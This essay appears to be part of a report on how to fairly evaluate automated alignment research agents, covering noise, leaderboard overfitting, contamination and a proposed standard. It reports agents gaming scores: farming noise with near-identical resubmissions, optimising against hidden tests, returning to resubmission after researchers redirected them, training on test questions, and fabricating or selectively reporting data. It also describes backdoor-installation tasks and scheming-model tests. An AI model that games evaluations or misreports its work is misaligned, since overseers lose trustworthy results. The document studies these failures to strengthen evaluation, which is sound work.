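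In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a task, typically for about 16 hours. A hidden evaluation scored every submission and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the agents could read one another's work. In check-ins, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve.

In the first case, the agents had to teach a model bundles of concepts, such as red, dog and triangle, so that it could fill in the missing ones when it saw only some of them. The best score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that one agent had decided the differences in hidden score among the leading methods were mostly noise, and had made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row. It said that its highest score would count in the final and that it would have stopped much earlier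 without the competition. Another agent had abandoned the public test and was optimising directly against the hidden one. The researcher hadn't noticed either behaviour, though the team believes the overall quality of the run didn't suffer.

The third case, in which the agents had to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing their opinions from Claude, went much worse. Language models judged the post. The agents noticed that the same text had scored 5.75 in one part of the judging and 3.0 another time. They all began resubmitting it, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed.

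The researchers asked the agents to try new things, changed the weights in the score and gave them a better draft written by a person. Each time, the agents soon went back to resubmitting. A second run with a different Claude model and no interventions ended the same way. The task was unusually bad because it fixed the conclusion in advance and had no objective measure of success. The researchers acknowledge that the biased framing may have encouraged the cheating. One agent started gathering real data after a restart cleared its memory, but it went back to chasing the score when it lost first place.

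The second case was the most successful. The task was to install a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further training on random data. The hidden test was too easy, and the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then built harder tests, used them to improve their methods, and found a way to make the backdoors last. A rerun with one fewer agent went roughly the same way.

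Arcadia's researchers think the agents did better work because they had no higher score to pursue. Part of the improvement may have a simpler explanation, which is that a lucky draw can't raise a score that is already at the maximum. Two runs of one task can't separate these explanations, and the task also defined success much more clearly than the blog post did. It would be unwise to set easy tests on purpose and hope that agents respond the same way.

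Telling an agent the true goal may not stop it from trying different seeds to get a better score. A commenter on the case studies described asking Claude Fable to write an algorithm that redraws images as polygons. The commenter told it that the true goal was a hidden test set and that the validation scores were only a proxy, and required 20 submissions. The last 13 were the same algorithm with different seeds. The problem also occurs in larger projects. The April study of weak-to-strong supervision reports seed picking, and the August study by Chen and colleagues flagged re-runs.

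### Rescoring, repeating and pairing

The remedy that takes the least compute is to retrain the winner with fresh seeds and report only the new scores. Because these scores weren't used to pick the winner, chance is as likely to make them too low as too high. The original score has to be left out, because averaging it with four new ones would keep a fifth of its bias.

Rescoring several finalists and picking the best again reintroduces some of the bias. If the ten leading methods are equally good and each gets five fresh scores with a noise of 3.5 points, the highest average will still be about 2.4 points too high. The final winner therefore needs another set of fresh scores. Leaderboards could also show the average of all submissions of the same method, which would remove most of the benefit of resubmitting a method until it gets a lucky score.

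Rerunning a technique with new seeds tests that technique, but a claim about the search that found it requires repeating the whole search. Rerunning only the last step can miss most of the noise. *GSLM2* (2026) reports this for a speech model trained in two stages, with an encoder that turns sound into units and a language model that learns from them. The encoder stage accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance from training, depending on the test, so retraining only the language model would have made the results look much more stable than they were.

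Repeating an experiment completely, including the hyperparameter search, takes a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues needed 1,070 hours for 100 complete repeats, but only 21 hours for a single hyperparameter search followed by 100 training runs. When those 100 runs varied only the initial weights, their average was at best about as precise as the average of two complete repeats. Also varying the data, its order and every other random choice took no extra compute, and made the average as precise as that of between two and 100 complete repeats, depending on the task. For models too large to train twice, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how much the score moves between the last few saved versions of a single run. This gives a rough estimate of the noise, but it can't show whether another seed would have failed completely.

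Comparing methods question by question on the same test reduces noise without extra training. Suppose method A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and method B answers 150 of the same 200. Judged by the totals alone, the five-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors and could easily be luck. But suppose the two methods disagree on just 14 questions, and B is right on 12 of them. Fourteen flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only 1.3% of the time, so B is probably better on questions of this kind.

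Wang gives a similar example with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by 11 points to reach the usual 5% significance level if the analysis ignores that they were tested on the same problems. Pairing the results by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

A paired test of two trained models still doesn't show whether training with another seed would have reversed the result. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest training both methods many times, pairing the runs on the same data and counting how often each method wins. In their simulations with 50 pairs, this test gave a false positive about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of the meaningful improvements. At half an hour per run, 50 pairs take 50 GPU-hours, as much as the search over 100 methods in the invented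 sycophancy example.

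## When test data steers the search

Scoring a winning method on fresh questions corrects for luck only if those questions had no influence on the method. They can influence it in three ways. An agent may use test scores to decide what to try next. A research field may tune its methods to one public benchmark for years. Or the language model behind the agent may have been trained on the benchmark or other people's solutions to it.

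### How much error feedback can add

Let *n* be the number of test questions and *k* the number of candidates scored on them. If someone fixes all *k* candidates before seeing any scores, then

$$P(\text{some score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

The right-hand side adds up each candidate's chance of a large error. Setting it to 5% and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}$$

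so the error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*). With 200 questions, the limit is 9.6 percentage points for one candidate, 14.7 for 150 and 16.3 for 1,000. Extra candidates cost very little.

The formula no longer holds if later candidates depend on earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that shows how large the error can get. Suppose the correct answers to 200 yes/no questions are coin flips, so nobody's true accuracy can be better than 50%. An attacker submits 150 random answer sheets and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then submits a final sheet that answers each question by majority vote among the kept sheets. Each kept sheet agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 69% on average, but it would average 50% on new questions. This 19-point error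 exceeds the 14.7-point limit for fixed candidates.

| Random sheets submitted | Average excess of the best sheet | Average excess of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 points | about 5 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points | about 11 points |
| 150 | 9.4 points | about 19 points |
| 1,000 | 11.5 points | about 40 points |

The vote's error grows roughly as √(*k* / *n*) until it approaches the maximum, so four times as many submissions double it.

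An AAR can't do this directly, because it submits training methods and doesn't see the individual questions. But hill-climbing, like the vote, builds on changes that raised the score only by luck. Its error is probably much closer to the middle column than to the last, but the formula for fixed candidates no longer guarantees that.

### What the Ladder changes

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how much participants can learn from a leaderboard. The organiser picks a step size, say two points. If a submission beats the best earlier score by more than two points, the participant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise the participant sees the old best score again and learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

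A score can climb by two points only about 50 times, so far fewer sequences of replies are possible than if the leaderboard showed every score. The error therefore stays below roughly (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3), even against a deliberate attack. The majority-vote attacker can now identify only the sheets that set a new record, and 150 random sheets set only a handful. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack badly inflated the score under ordinary scoring, but under the Ladder it inflated the score no more than luck would.

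The Ladder also did little harm to honest competitors. When Blum and Hardt recalculated the leaderboard of a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, only a few of the top ten changed places. They used a version that needs no preset step and shows a new score only if it beats the old one by at least one standard error of the difference. Requiring this margin would also make noise farming less rewarding.

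The guarantee is weak for small tests. With *k* = 150 candidates and *n* = 200 questions, (log *k* / *n*)^(1/3) is about 0.29, or 29 points, which is more than the damage from the attack. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces the error from *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4) by adding randomness, but this still requires many questions. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when participants have several accounts, the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a team of agents that share their results should count as one participant.

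### Overtuning in hyperparameter optimisation

Ordinary searches don't attack their validation data on purpose, so the worst case says little about how much they overfit. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured this using records from seven large studies. Overtuning happens when a search replaces its current best setting with one that has a better validation score but is really worse. After *t* trials, its size is

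$$\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

where λ\*ₜ is the setting with the best validation score so far and "test" is its error on separate data. Suppose the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader has 15%, and the final choice has 17%. The search has lost two of the five points it could have gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.4. A value above 1 means that the final setting is worse than the first one.

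About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. But about 10% ended with a worse setting than they started with. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, some of which probably also ended below their starting point.

In the one study that Schneider and colleagues analysed more closely, having 5,000 examples instead of 500 nearly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging the validation score over many splits of the data reduced the odds by more than a third. Longer searches overtuned more often, although this effect levelled off.

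They also compared random search with two optimisers that use earlier scores, HEBO and SMAC, at 250 trials each. The optimisers were slightly more likely to overtune, but lost about a quarter less when they did. HEBO's final settings also did better on the test data than random search's. Using earlier scores therefore helped overall, though most of these runs started with much more data than a 200-question alignment test provides.

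### A whole field on one benchmark

Architecture search relied heavily on CIFAR-10. Researchers typically used part of its training images to choose networks, then reported accuracy on its test images. Other groups built on whatever had scored well, so the test images influenced the field even when each group used them only once. Some groups used them more directly. Li and Talwalkar, for example, scored candidates on the test set. On ImageNet, most papers developed and evaluated their models on the same validation images.

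With lookup tables such as NAS-Bench-101, reusing test data takes almost no computation. NAS-Bench-201 is a smaller table of 15,625 networks, each with six connections and five options per connection. It lists how well each network does on three image datasets. Searches that use language models still rely on these tables. *LM-Searcher* (2025) reports results on both, and *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning* (2026) uses NAS-Bench-201. In the 2026 paper, the search runs five times per dataset, with 200 lookups per run, and each run picks the network with the best validation accuracy.

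That procedure is sound within a run, but the designer of a new search method can rerun it on the same table as often as they like, adjusting the prompt or the settings until the published comparison looks good. A search method also has little room to improve on random choice, since 200 random lookups in the table have an 87% chance of finding a network in the top 1%.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether years of reusing the same test sets had made the scores meaningless. They collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

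But the rankings hardly changed. The best CIFAR-10 model, which used an automatically discovered way of altering the training images, fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and stayed first. On ImageNet, NASNet rose from fourth place to first, while PNASNet, also found by automated search, fell from first to third. Both scored 72.2% on the new images, compared with 67.0% for ResNet-152, a standard human design, so their advantage was real.

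Newer models' lead over older ones grew on the new test images. A one-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 test became about 1.7 points on the new one, and a one-point lead on the old ImageNet test became 1.1 points. The lead grew partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ, but there is no sign that the newer models lost more accuracy than the older ones, as they should have if they had mainly adapted to the old images.

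Recht and colleagues think the accuracy fell mainly because the new images were slightly harder. They made three versions of the ImageNet test, which differed in how many human labellers had agreed that an image belonged to its class. Average accuracy varied by 14 points between the versions. They can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by a similar amount, which would leave the rankings unchanged. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) similarly found little substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions when they compared the public rankings, which competitors could see throughout, with final rankings on separate data.

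### Why agents might be different

This is reassuring about image classification, but there are several reasons to doubt it applies to AARs. One is that smaller tests leave more noise to fit. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a model with 95% accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points. At 50% accuracy on a 200-question test, the standard error is 3.5 points.

An AAR's candidates also differ from one another more than image classifiers do. Recht and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may have avoided overfitting because researchers trained them all in similar ways on the same images. An AAR usually writes or selects its own training data, which can gradually shift toward whatever scores well on the test.

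An agent also works faster and with less outside correction. When an image classifier did well, other laboratories tried it on new problems and could drop it if it failed. An agent can make hundreds of guided attempts in a few days, before anyone else uses its method. The agents in the April 2026 study of weak-to-strong supervision could request unlimited scores.

Direct tests of research agents are more encouraging than these arguments. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude Opus agents improve models on eight datasets, including one of human preferences between chatbot answers. In each of up to several hundred rounds, the agents edited a training script and received a validation score. On all eight datasets, performance on separate data the agents never saw closely followed the validation score.

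The researchers then replaced the score with a single bit showing only whether the new model was the best so far. The agents did as well or slightly better, apparently because their options differed enough that a yes or no was sufficient. This method is easy to copy in alignment research, and it gives an agent much less information to overfit to.

The smallest validation sets in these experiments, however, had 5,000 examples. For 50 attempts with seven improvements, the simplest version of the one-bit guarantee puts every winning score within 4.7 points of its true value. With 200 questions, the margin would widen to about 24 points. Neither the experiments nor the mathematics shows that one-bit feedback works well on a test that small, although it might in practice.

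Bertran and colleagues also got the agents to overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. The agents often trained on those examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. To test for overfitting, a language model summarised the method in at most 128 tokens, and a fresh agent tried to reproduce the result from the summary and the training data alone. The fresh agent failed in all 38 of those cases and in only 6 of the other 64. The same test would suit alignment techniques, since a good one should be reproducible from a short description.

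Agents can also go wrong because their scores are unreliable. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions. When the agents split the data and scored their own models, they ranked on average at the 57th percentile of human competitors after 24 hours and did no better after 72 hours. When the researchers fixed the split, hid the labels and did the scoring, the agents reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours.

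Hambardzumyan and colleagues blame this kind of stagnation on noise and errors in the agents' own scoring, rather than on overfitting, as earlier papers had. Their reason is that in AIRA2, picking the final model with the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as picking it with unseen data. The scoring problems included lucky data splits, and bugs that gave a model a perfect score and blocked all further progress.

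They also tested a version close to the blind sampler, in which each agent started every attempt without seeing earlier ones, though it could still run experiments within an attempt. This version reached only the 65th percentile after 72 hours, 11 points below the full system. Each average has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the difference is fairly good evidence that feedback between attempts helped. Hiding every score from an agent would keep test data from steering its search, but it could also make its results worse.

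In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents fine-tune a small language model for a given benchmark, and some cheated by training it on the test questions, against the rules. A language-model judge checks for this and gives any run it catches the untrained model's score. Agents can also follow the rules and still use test scores to guide their choices. In one published example, Claude Opus 4.5 checked two versions of its model on 150 of HumanEval's 164 problems before submitting. Hundreds of such checks could inflate a score, though two can hardly do so. Hiding one benchmark from the agents altogether, as Chen and colleagues did in August 2026, guards against this.

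### When the model already knows the answers

A hidden test doesn't help if the language model can get the answers elsewhere. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that keeping test questions private only prevents a model from reading those questions beforehand. The model may still have read the papers the questions came from, or may find the answers online during the test.

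Angulo and colleagues count prior knowledge as contamination only if it lets a system get its score without the ability that the score is supposed to measure. If an AAR remembers a published technique for reducing sycophancy and applies it well, the technique is just as useful, but the result is poor evidence that the AAR can discover techniques. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the risk of contamination as greatest for benchmarks that ask agents to reproduce or rediscover published results, since the models were very likely trained on the papers.

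*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes a search for copied code in an agent's work on 30 past Kaggle competitions. The researchers used a plagiarism detector to compare the agent's programs with 1,350 human solutions, about 925,000 pairs. They also compared the human solutions with one another to see how similar independently written programs are. They found no sign of copying in the agent's code. But they pooled all 30 competitions, so most pairs were answers to different problems, and a few copied programs could easily go unnoticed. A plagiarism detector also can't detect whether the agent remembered the winning idea and wrote its own code for it.

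Using a language model to judge originality is easier but less convincing. In *MLE-STAR* (2025), a Gemini model compared another Gemini model's solutions with popular Kaggle discussions and classified all 75 pairs as sufficiently different. The test was whether the solution had just copied the discussion, so a solution that borrowed only the main idea could easily pass.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses a better test of whether models have memorised a benchmark for coding agents. The researchers showed each model the first 40% of a block of code and checked whether it could continue the code almost word for word. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 19% of the benchmark's blocks and Claude Fable 5 for 15%. Fable 5 did about equally well on other code of the same age from the same projects, so it had apparently memorised the projects in general. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models managed 2%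 to 10%, about the same as on code written after their training ended, which they could only have guessed.

None of the models that had memorised the code of ten or more projects solved tasks from those projects measurably more often. Contamination therefore doesn't always explain a high score, so a study has to check both whether it occurred and whether it raised the score.

*LM-Searcher* includes a different check for whether the model was mostly recalling the best networks from published papers. The researchers scrambled the list of past results so that accuracies no longer matched their networks, and the search did much worse. Scrambling should have had less effect on a model that relied mostly on recall.

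*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) attributes part of the performance of web-searching agents to benchmark answers they found online. This contamination is hard to detect in commercial systems, which often show only a summary and some links. Anyone who runs an AAR with web access should therefore keep a full record of its searches and the pages it opened.

Comparing an agent with the blind sampler controls for some of this, because both draw on the same memorized material. *AgentGA* (2026) makes a similar point about its own Kaggle comparisons, but adds that two systems may use what the model has memorized differently. For instance, a long search has more chances to produce a solution the model has partly memorized.

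The cleanest test uses problems that nobody has solved yet. *CoMind* (2025) tested its agent in eight Kaggle competitions that were still running, so the winning solutions did not yet exist. Alignment researchers could similarly write new test questions after an agent has settled on its method.

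## A standard for judging automated alignment results

Earlier automated searches suggest eight requirements for a fair test of an AAR. The compute estimates below are for a search that trains 150 methods for half an hour each, which takes 75 GPU-hours. Anthropic's search for a way to reduce deception in a small model was about this size, with more than 150 attempts.

| Requirement | Error it removes | Extra GPU-hours | In an existing checklist? |
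|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare with repeated sampling from the same language model, and with a standard technique | Crediting the search with what the language model already knew | 75 | Lindauer and Hutter; Gideoni and colleagues |
| 2. Count everything each side uses, and match it | Mistaking a bigger budget for a better method | None | Both |
| 3. Tune the standard technique as hard as the new one | Mistaking tuning for a new idea | 20 | Both, in part |
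| 4. Retrain the winners with fresh seeds, and repeat the whole search | Lucky scores and lucky searches | 320 | Both, in part |
| 5. Score the final methods once on an untouched test set | Methods fitted to the test questions | Scoring only | Both, in part |
| 6. Test on other models and data, named in advance | Techniques that work in only one place | 17 | No |
| 7. Measure side effects finely enough to detect a meaningful loss | Fixes that damage the model elsewhere | 5 | No |
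| 8. Report every attempt | Selective reporting | None | Lindauer and Hutter, in part |

Lindauer and Hutter wrote their 14 best practices for architecture search, and Gideoni and colleagues wrote theirs for systems that evolve programs. Neither list requires each study to show transfer. Lindauer and Hutter worried that more than 300 papers had relied mainly on CIFAR-10 and Penn Treebank. They compared this to "testing on our training set of two samples", but they proposed that the field build more benchmarks. Side effects matter more in alignment than in image classification, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a jailbreak test.

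### A fair opponent

The blind sampler should have the same literature survey and GPU-hours as the AAR, and about as many tokens. Someone should name the standard technique before the search starts, so that nobody can pick a weak one afterwards. For sycophancy, the standard technique could be consistency training.

Budgets should include the searches that lost. If a team runs *k* searches and then validates each winner, Lindauer and Hutter count the cost as

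$$k \cdot (T_{\text{search}} + T_{\text{valid}})$$

Suppose a laboratory runs four searches of 75 GPU-hours each and retrains each winner five times, which takes 2.5 GPU-hours per winner. The total budget is 310 GPU-hours, so the blind sampler should also get 310, even if the paper describes only one of the searches.

Lindauer and Hutter also count the time people spend tuning a search method before it works on a new dataset. If a method needs that tuning, they point out, it has just replaced one kind of manual work with another. The time researchers spend rewriting an AAR's instructions partway through a run should be counted for the same reason.

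Even if each technique gets 20 tuning runs, the AAR's technique has a head start, because some of the 150 attempts were probably small changes to it. Evaluators can estimate how many from the log of attempts, and should give the standard technique that many extra runs.

### Repeats and new questions

Five fresh seeds per finalist are enough to remove most of the luck from a technique's score. Comparing the AAR with the blind sampler as search methods requires at least three complete searches by each. If the two are equally good, the chance that all three AAR searches beat all three sampler searches is 1 in 20. With two searches each, the chance is 1 in 6, so winning every comparison would be weak evidence that the AAR is better.

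Single searches are hard to interpret, as an experiment by Chen and colleagues shows. They removed one part of their sycophancy system at a time and ran each version once. Without the forum where agents share results, the headroom closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature review, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The full system scored 23.3% in one comparison and 29.4% in the other. If those two runs had the same set-up and length, chance alone produced a gap of 6.1 points, about the same as the 6.2-point drop without the forum. Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive, which seems right.

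The untouched test set requires no extra training, but someone has to write or find the questions. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an effective size of at least 300 for agent scaffolds, and they count ten answers to each of 30 questions as 300. Repeated answers reduce the noise from the model's sampling, but they don't help if the 30 questions are unusually easy, so an alignment test should have at least 300 different questions. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points with 300 questions and 3 points with 1,000.

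If the winning method fails on the test questions, the researchers can't try the runner-up on the same questions and still call the test untouched. They need to use new questions or make a weaker claim.

### Transfer and side effects

A transfer test should cover at least one other model of similar size, one several times larger, and one new kind of data. Researchers have to name the models and data in advance, because with ten models to choose from they could probably find two on which almost any technique looks good.

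They should also say what kind of transfer they expect. Chen and colleagues use new scenarios from the same benchmark, datasets from a different domain, or a different format, such as an agent using tools, but keep the underlying cause of the failure the same. For deception, they train and test on models that lie under pressure, and treat models that lie because someone told them to as a separate problem. That is reasonable, but success on such a test shows only that a technique reduces one kind of lying, so other kinds need their own tests.

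Side effects are hard to measure. Chen and colleagues test general ability with 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school mathematics problems and 200 prompts with checkable instructions. They reject a method if the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score on any of these tests lies entirely below the untrained model's. This requires a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, and they acknowledge that the check can only rule out a collapse.

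The easiest improvement is to compare the two models question by question. If they disagree on 15% of the questions, the margin of error for the difference is about 5 points with 200 questions and about 2 points with 1,300. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, and the model only has to pick a letter for each, so a larger sample takes little computing. Other tests may need new questions to get a larger sample.

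The pass rule should also change, because a noisier test currently makes it easier for a harmful method to pass. It would be better to pass a method only if the confidence interval rules out a loss larger than some limit, say three points. Under this rule, a harmless method would pass about 20% of the time with 200 questions and about 80% of the time with 1,300.

Researchers should also check for other alignment failures, because fixing one can make another worse. Chen and colleagues give the example of consistency training, which can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. In their work on larger models, they also reject methods that make the model refuse more harmless requests.

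### A record of every attempt

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The researchers invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the language models could not have seen it in training. Both systems used test scores to choose which experiments to report, favouring high scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes made up data or used only part of the data they had, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

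Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for such problems. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about as good as a coin toss, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code. The model will still miss a lot at that accuracy, but people can read the logs too.

For an AAR, the record should include each method's code, seed and score, along with the failures and any searches the team abandoned. Keeping this record takes almost no effort. Readers can use it to estimate how much of the winner's lead was luck, and to plot the best score at each budget. Chen and colleagues also freeze the agents' short papers before training, so an agent can't change its explanation to fit the result. Other projects could easily do the same.

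### The bill for 150 methods

Most of the extra cost comes from claims about the search. Someone who wants to claim only that the AAR's technique beats the standard one needs

- 20 GPU-hours to tune both techniques,
- 5 GPU-hours to retrain each with five fresh seeds,
- about 17 GPU-hours to train both on two other models, one of them 4.5 times as large, with three seeds each,
- about 5 GPU-hours to measure side effects on larger tests.

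That comes to 47 GPU-hours, or about 60% more than the original search.

Testing whether the AAR searches better than the blind sampler takes another 390 GPU-hours: 75 for the first sampler run, 300 for two more searches on each side, and 15 for retraining the six winners. In total, the standard adds about 437 GPU-hours to a search that takes 75, making the project nearly seven times as large. This total excludes routine scoring, which could add a lot because Chen and colleagues allow up to about half an hour per benchmark.

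The monetary cost is still modest. Chen and colleagues estimate that running one agent costs about $4 an hour, so a team of five costs at most $960 over 48 hours. Two more AAR searches and three sampler runs would therefore cost up to $4,800, plus about $1,300 for computing if a GPU-hour costs $3. Chen and colleagues pay human researchers $150 an hour, so asking four of them to spend eight hours each on one alignment failure would also cost $4,800. A laboratory that can afford this human comparison can probably afford to test the blind sampler too.

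### Objections to the standard

Human research seldom meets this standard. Lindauer and Hutter suggest opening five recent papers on architecture search at random, and expect readers to find most of the mistakes on their list. They say their own papers are imperfect too. A comparison between AARs and people therefore has to apply the same rules to both. For example, it would be unfair to dismiss an AAR's result for lacking repeats but accept a human result that also lacks them.

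But there are good reasons to hold an AAR to a higher standard. It makes many more attempts than a person, so choosing the best one introduces more bias. Its work is also much easier to repeat, because it can start again from an empty memory file as often as the budget allows, while a researcher can't forget a good method they have already found.

Another objection is that a technique that works is useful no matter who found it. This is true, and it makes the 390 GPU-hours of search comparisons unnecessary. The other 47 GPU-hours of tests are still needed, because a technique isn't useful if it scored well by luck, fails on the next model or damages other abilities. Gideoni and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they are proposing a search method or demonstrating a discovery. The objection no longer holds when someone uses the discovery to justify buying more agents or giving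 them more of the research.

The compute needed for repeated searches is a more serious problem when experiments are long. Gideoni and colleagues cite a thorough comparison of several agents on Kaggle competitions, which took an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Lindauer and Hutter recommend multiple runs only where the budget allows, and suggest doing most repeats on tables of precomputed results. Nobody can build such a table for an AAR that writes its own code, because that would require training every possible program in advance.

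A team can save compute by running three independent searches of 50 attempts each instead of one search of 150, and doing the same with the blind sampler. With half-hour experiments, this adds 90 GPU-hours instead of 390, including fresh seeds for the winners. The result then applies only to searches of 50 attempts, and an AAR that learns slowly might do better than the sampler in a longer search. A team that can't spare even 90 GPU-hours can still publish the technique without making a claim about the search.

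### Tasks without a reliable score

All of these requirements assume that a score exists and that a higher score is better. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks have no such score.

They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. Nobody can fully specify what a bus looks like, but people can tell whether a photograph contains one. In others, human judgement is wrong in systematic ways, so people can't reliably check the work or train an agent to do it by approving good answers.

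One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about a model's behaviour in the real world. Developers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much these reveal. Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. For example, an agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret a suspicious conversation.

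Another difficulty is combining evidence from many studies. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers, each with some evidence that the next model is not scheming, meaning it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. The papers look convincing together, but they might all depend on the same theory of how models behave.

For illustration, suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. A safe model always passes each of ten tests, and a scheming model passes each one half the time. If the tests are independent, a model that passes all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being scheming. But suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming model pass. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, and passing another 90 tests with the same possible flaw would leave it at about 9%.

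Fresh seeds and larger test sets reduce random noise, but they don't help with a false assumption that affects every seed and question. Testing whether the result transfers to other models might expose the assumption, unless the new tests also depend on it.

People make correlated errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors in AI research to be more correlated, because many copies of one model share the same weights and training. They also expect these errors to be harder to spot. For example, an agent might reveal to a model that it is being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py", and a human reviewer might not think to look for that mistake. Training agents on human approval also tends to leave in place the mistakes that people don't notice. In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such mistakes, but here a wrong conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous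 model before that happens.

This is a strong argument against treating a passed benchmark as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against using AARs on problems that have scores. Chen and colleagues reply that measurable failures are a natural place to start because public benchmarks already exist, human time limits how fast people can test fixes, and judging fixes on benchmarks chosen in advance leaves an agent less room to persuade anyone of a false result. They accept that their findings may not carry over to open-ended research. They also didn't test whether their fixes still work after extensive further training on other tasks, and an AAR can't work on a failure that nobody has built a benchmark for.

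Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that much of alignment research is already measurable. For instance, researchers can use automated audits to score a finished model's behaviour, and automated attacks to score the safeguards around a model that might be misaligned. In other areas, they could write a scoring guide, let agents optimise against it, and fix the loopholes this exposes. Leike also suggests asking models to replicate the most interesting results many times. This would catch lucky results, but copies of the same model could easily repeat the same mistake.

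Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, even though much of its research on supervising stronger models focused on them. In the report on its April 2026 experiment, Anthropic says that automated research is already practical on problems with gradable outcomes, and that the bottleneck is moving to designing good evaluations. Designing an evaluation is partly a fuzzy task, because someone has to judge whether a higher score means a safer model. Automating the crisp part of the work therefore makes the remaining human judgements more important, since hundreds of methods may be evaluated on one benchmark.

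Researchers can still test AARs on some fuzzy tasks if they know the answer and the agent doesn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the language model's training cutoff, or questions that only specialists can judge. For example, an AAR could read the early results of a finished project and predict which conclusions held up. The blind sampler could make the same predictions without feedback, and specialists could score both.

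## Agents against researchers on weak-to-strong supervision

If AI models become better than people at some kinds of work, people will have trouble grading that work. A reviewer reading a million lines of complicated code may approve it without noticing a security hole, and training on such approvals could teach a model to write code that only looks safe. Weak-to-strong supervision lets researchers study this problem in experiments they can score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human reviewer with a small language model and the more capable system with a larger one. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the same problem to a team of AARs and reported that the agents beat human researchers by a wide margin.

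### The performance gap

Each experiment involves three models.

1. Weak teacher. The researchers train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. It gets some of them wrong.
2. Student. They train a large model on the teacher's labels, including the mistakes.
3. Ceiling. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it does with full supervision.

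They test all three and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{fully supervised ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. The gap is 20 percentage points, so each point the student gains over the teacher adds 0.05 to its PGR. A student with 64.6% accuracy has a PGR of 0.23, and one with 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. PGR is negative if the student does worse than the teacher, and above 1 if it exceeds the ceiling.

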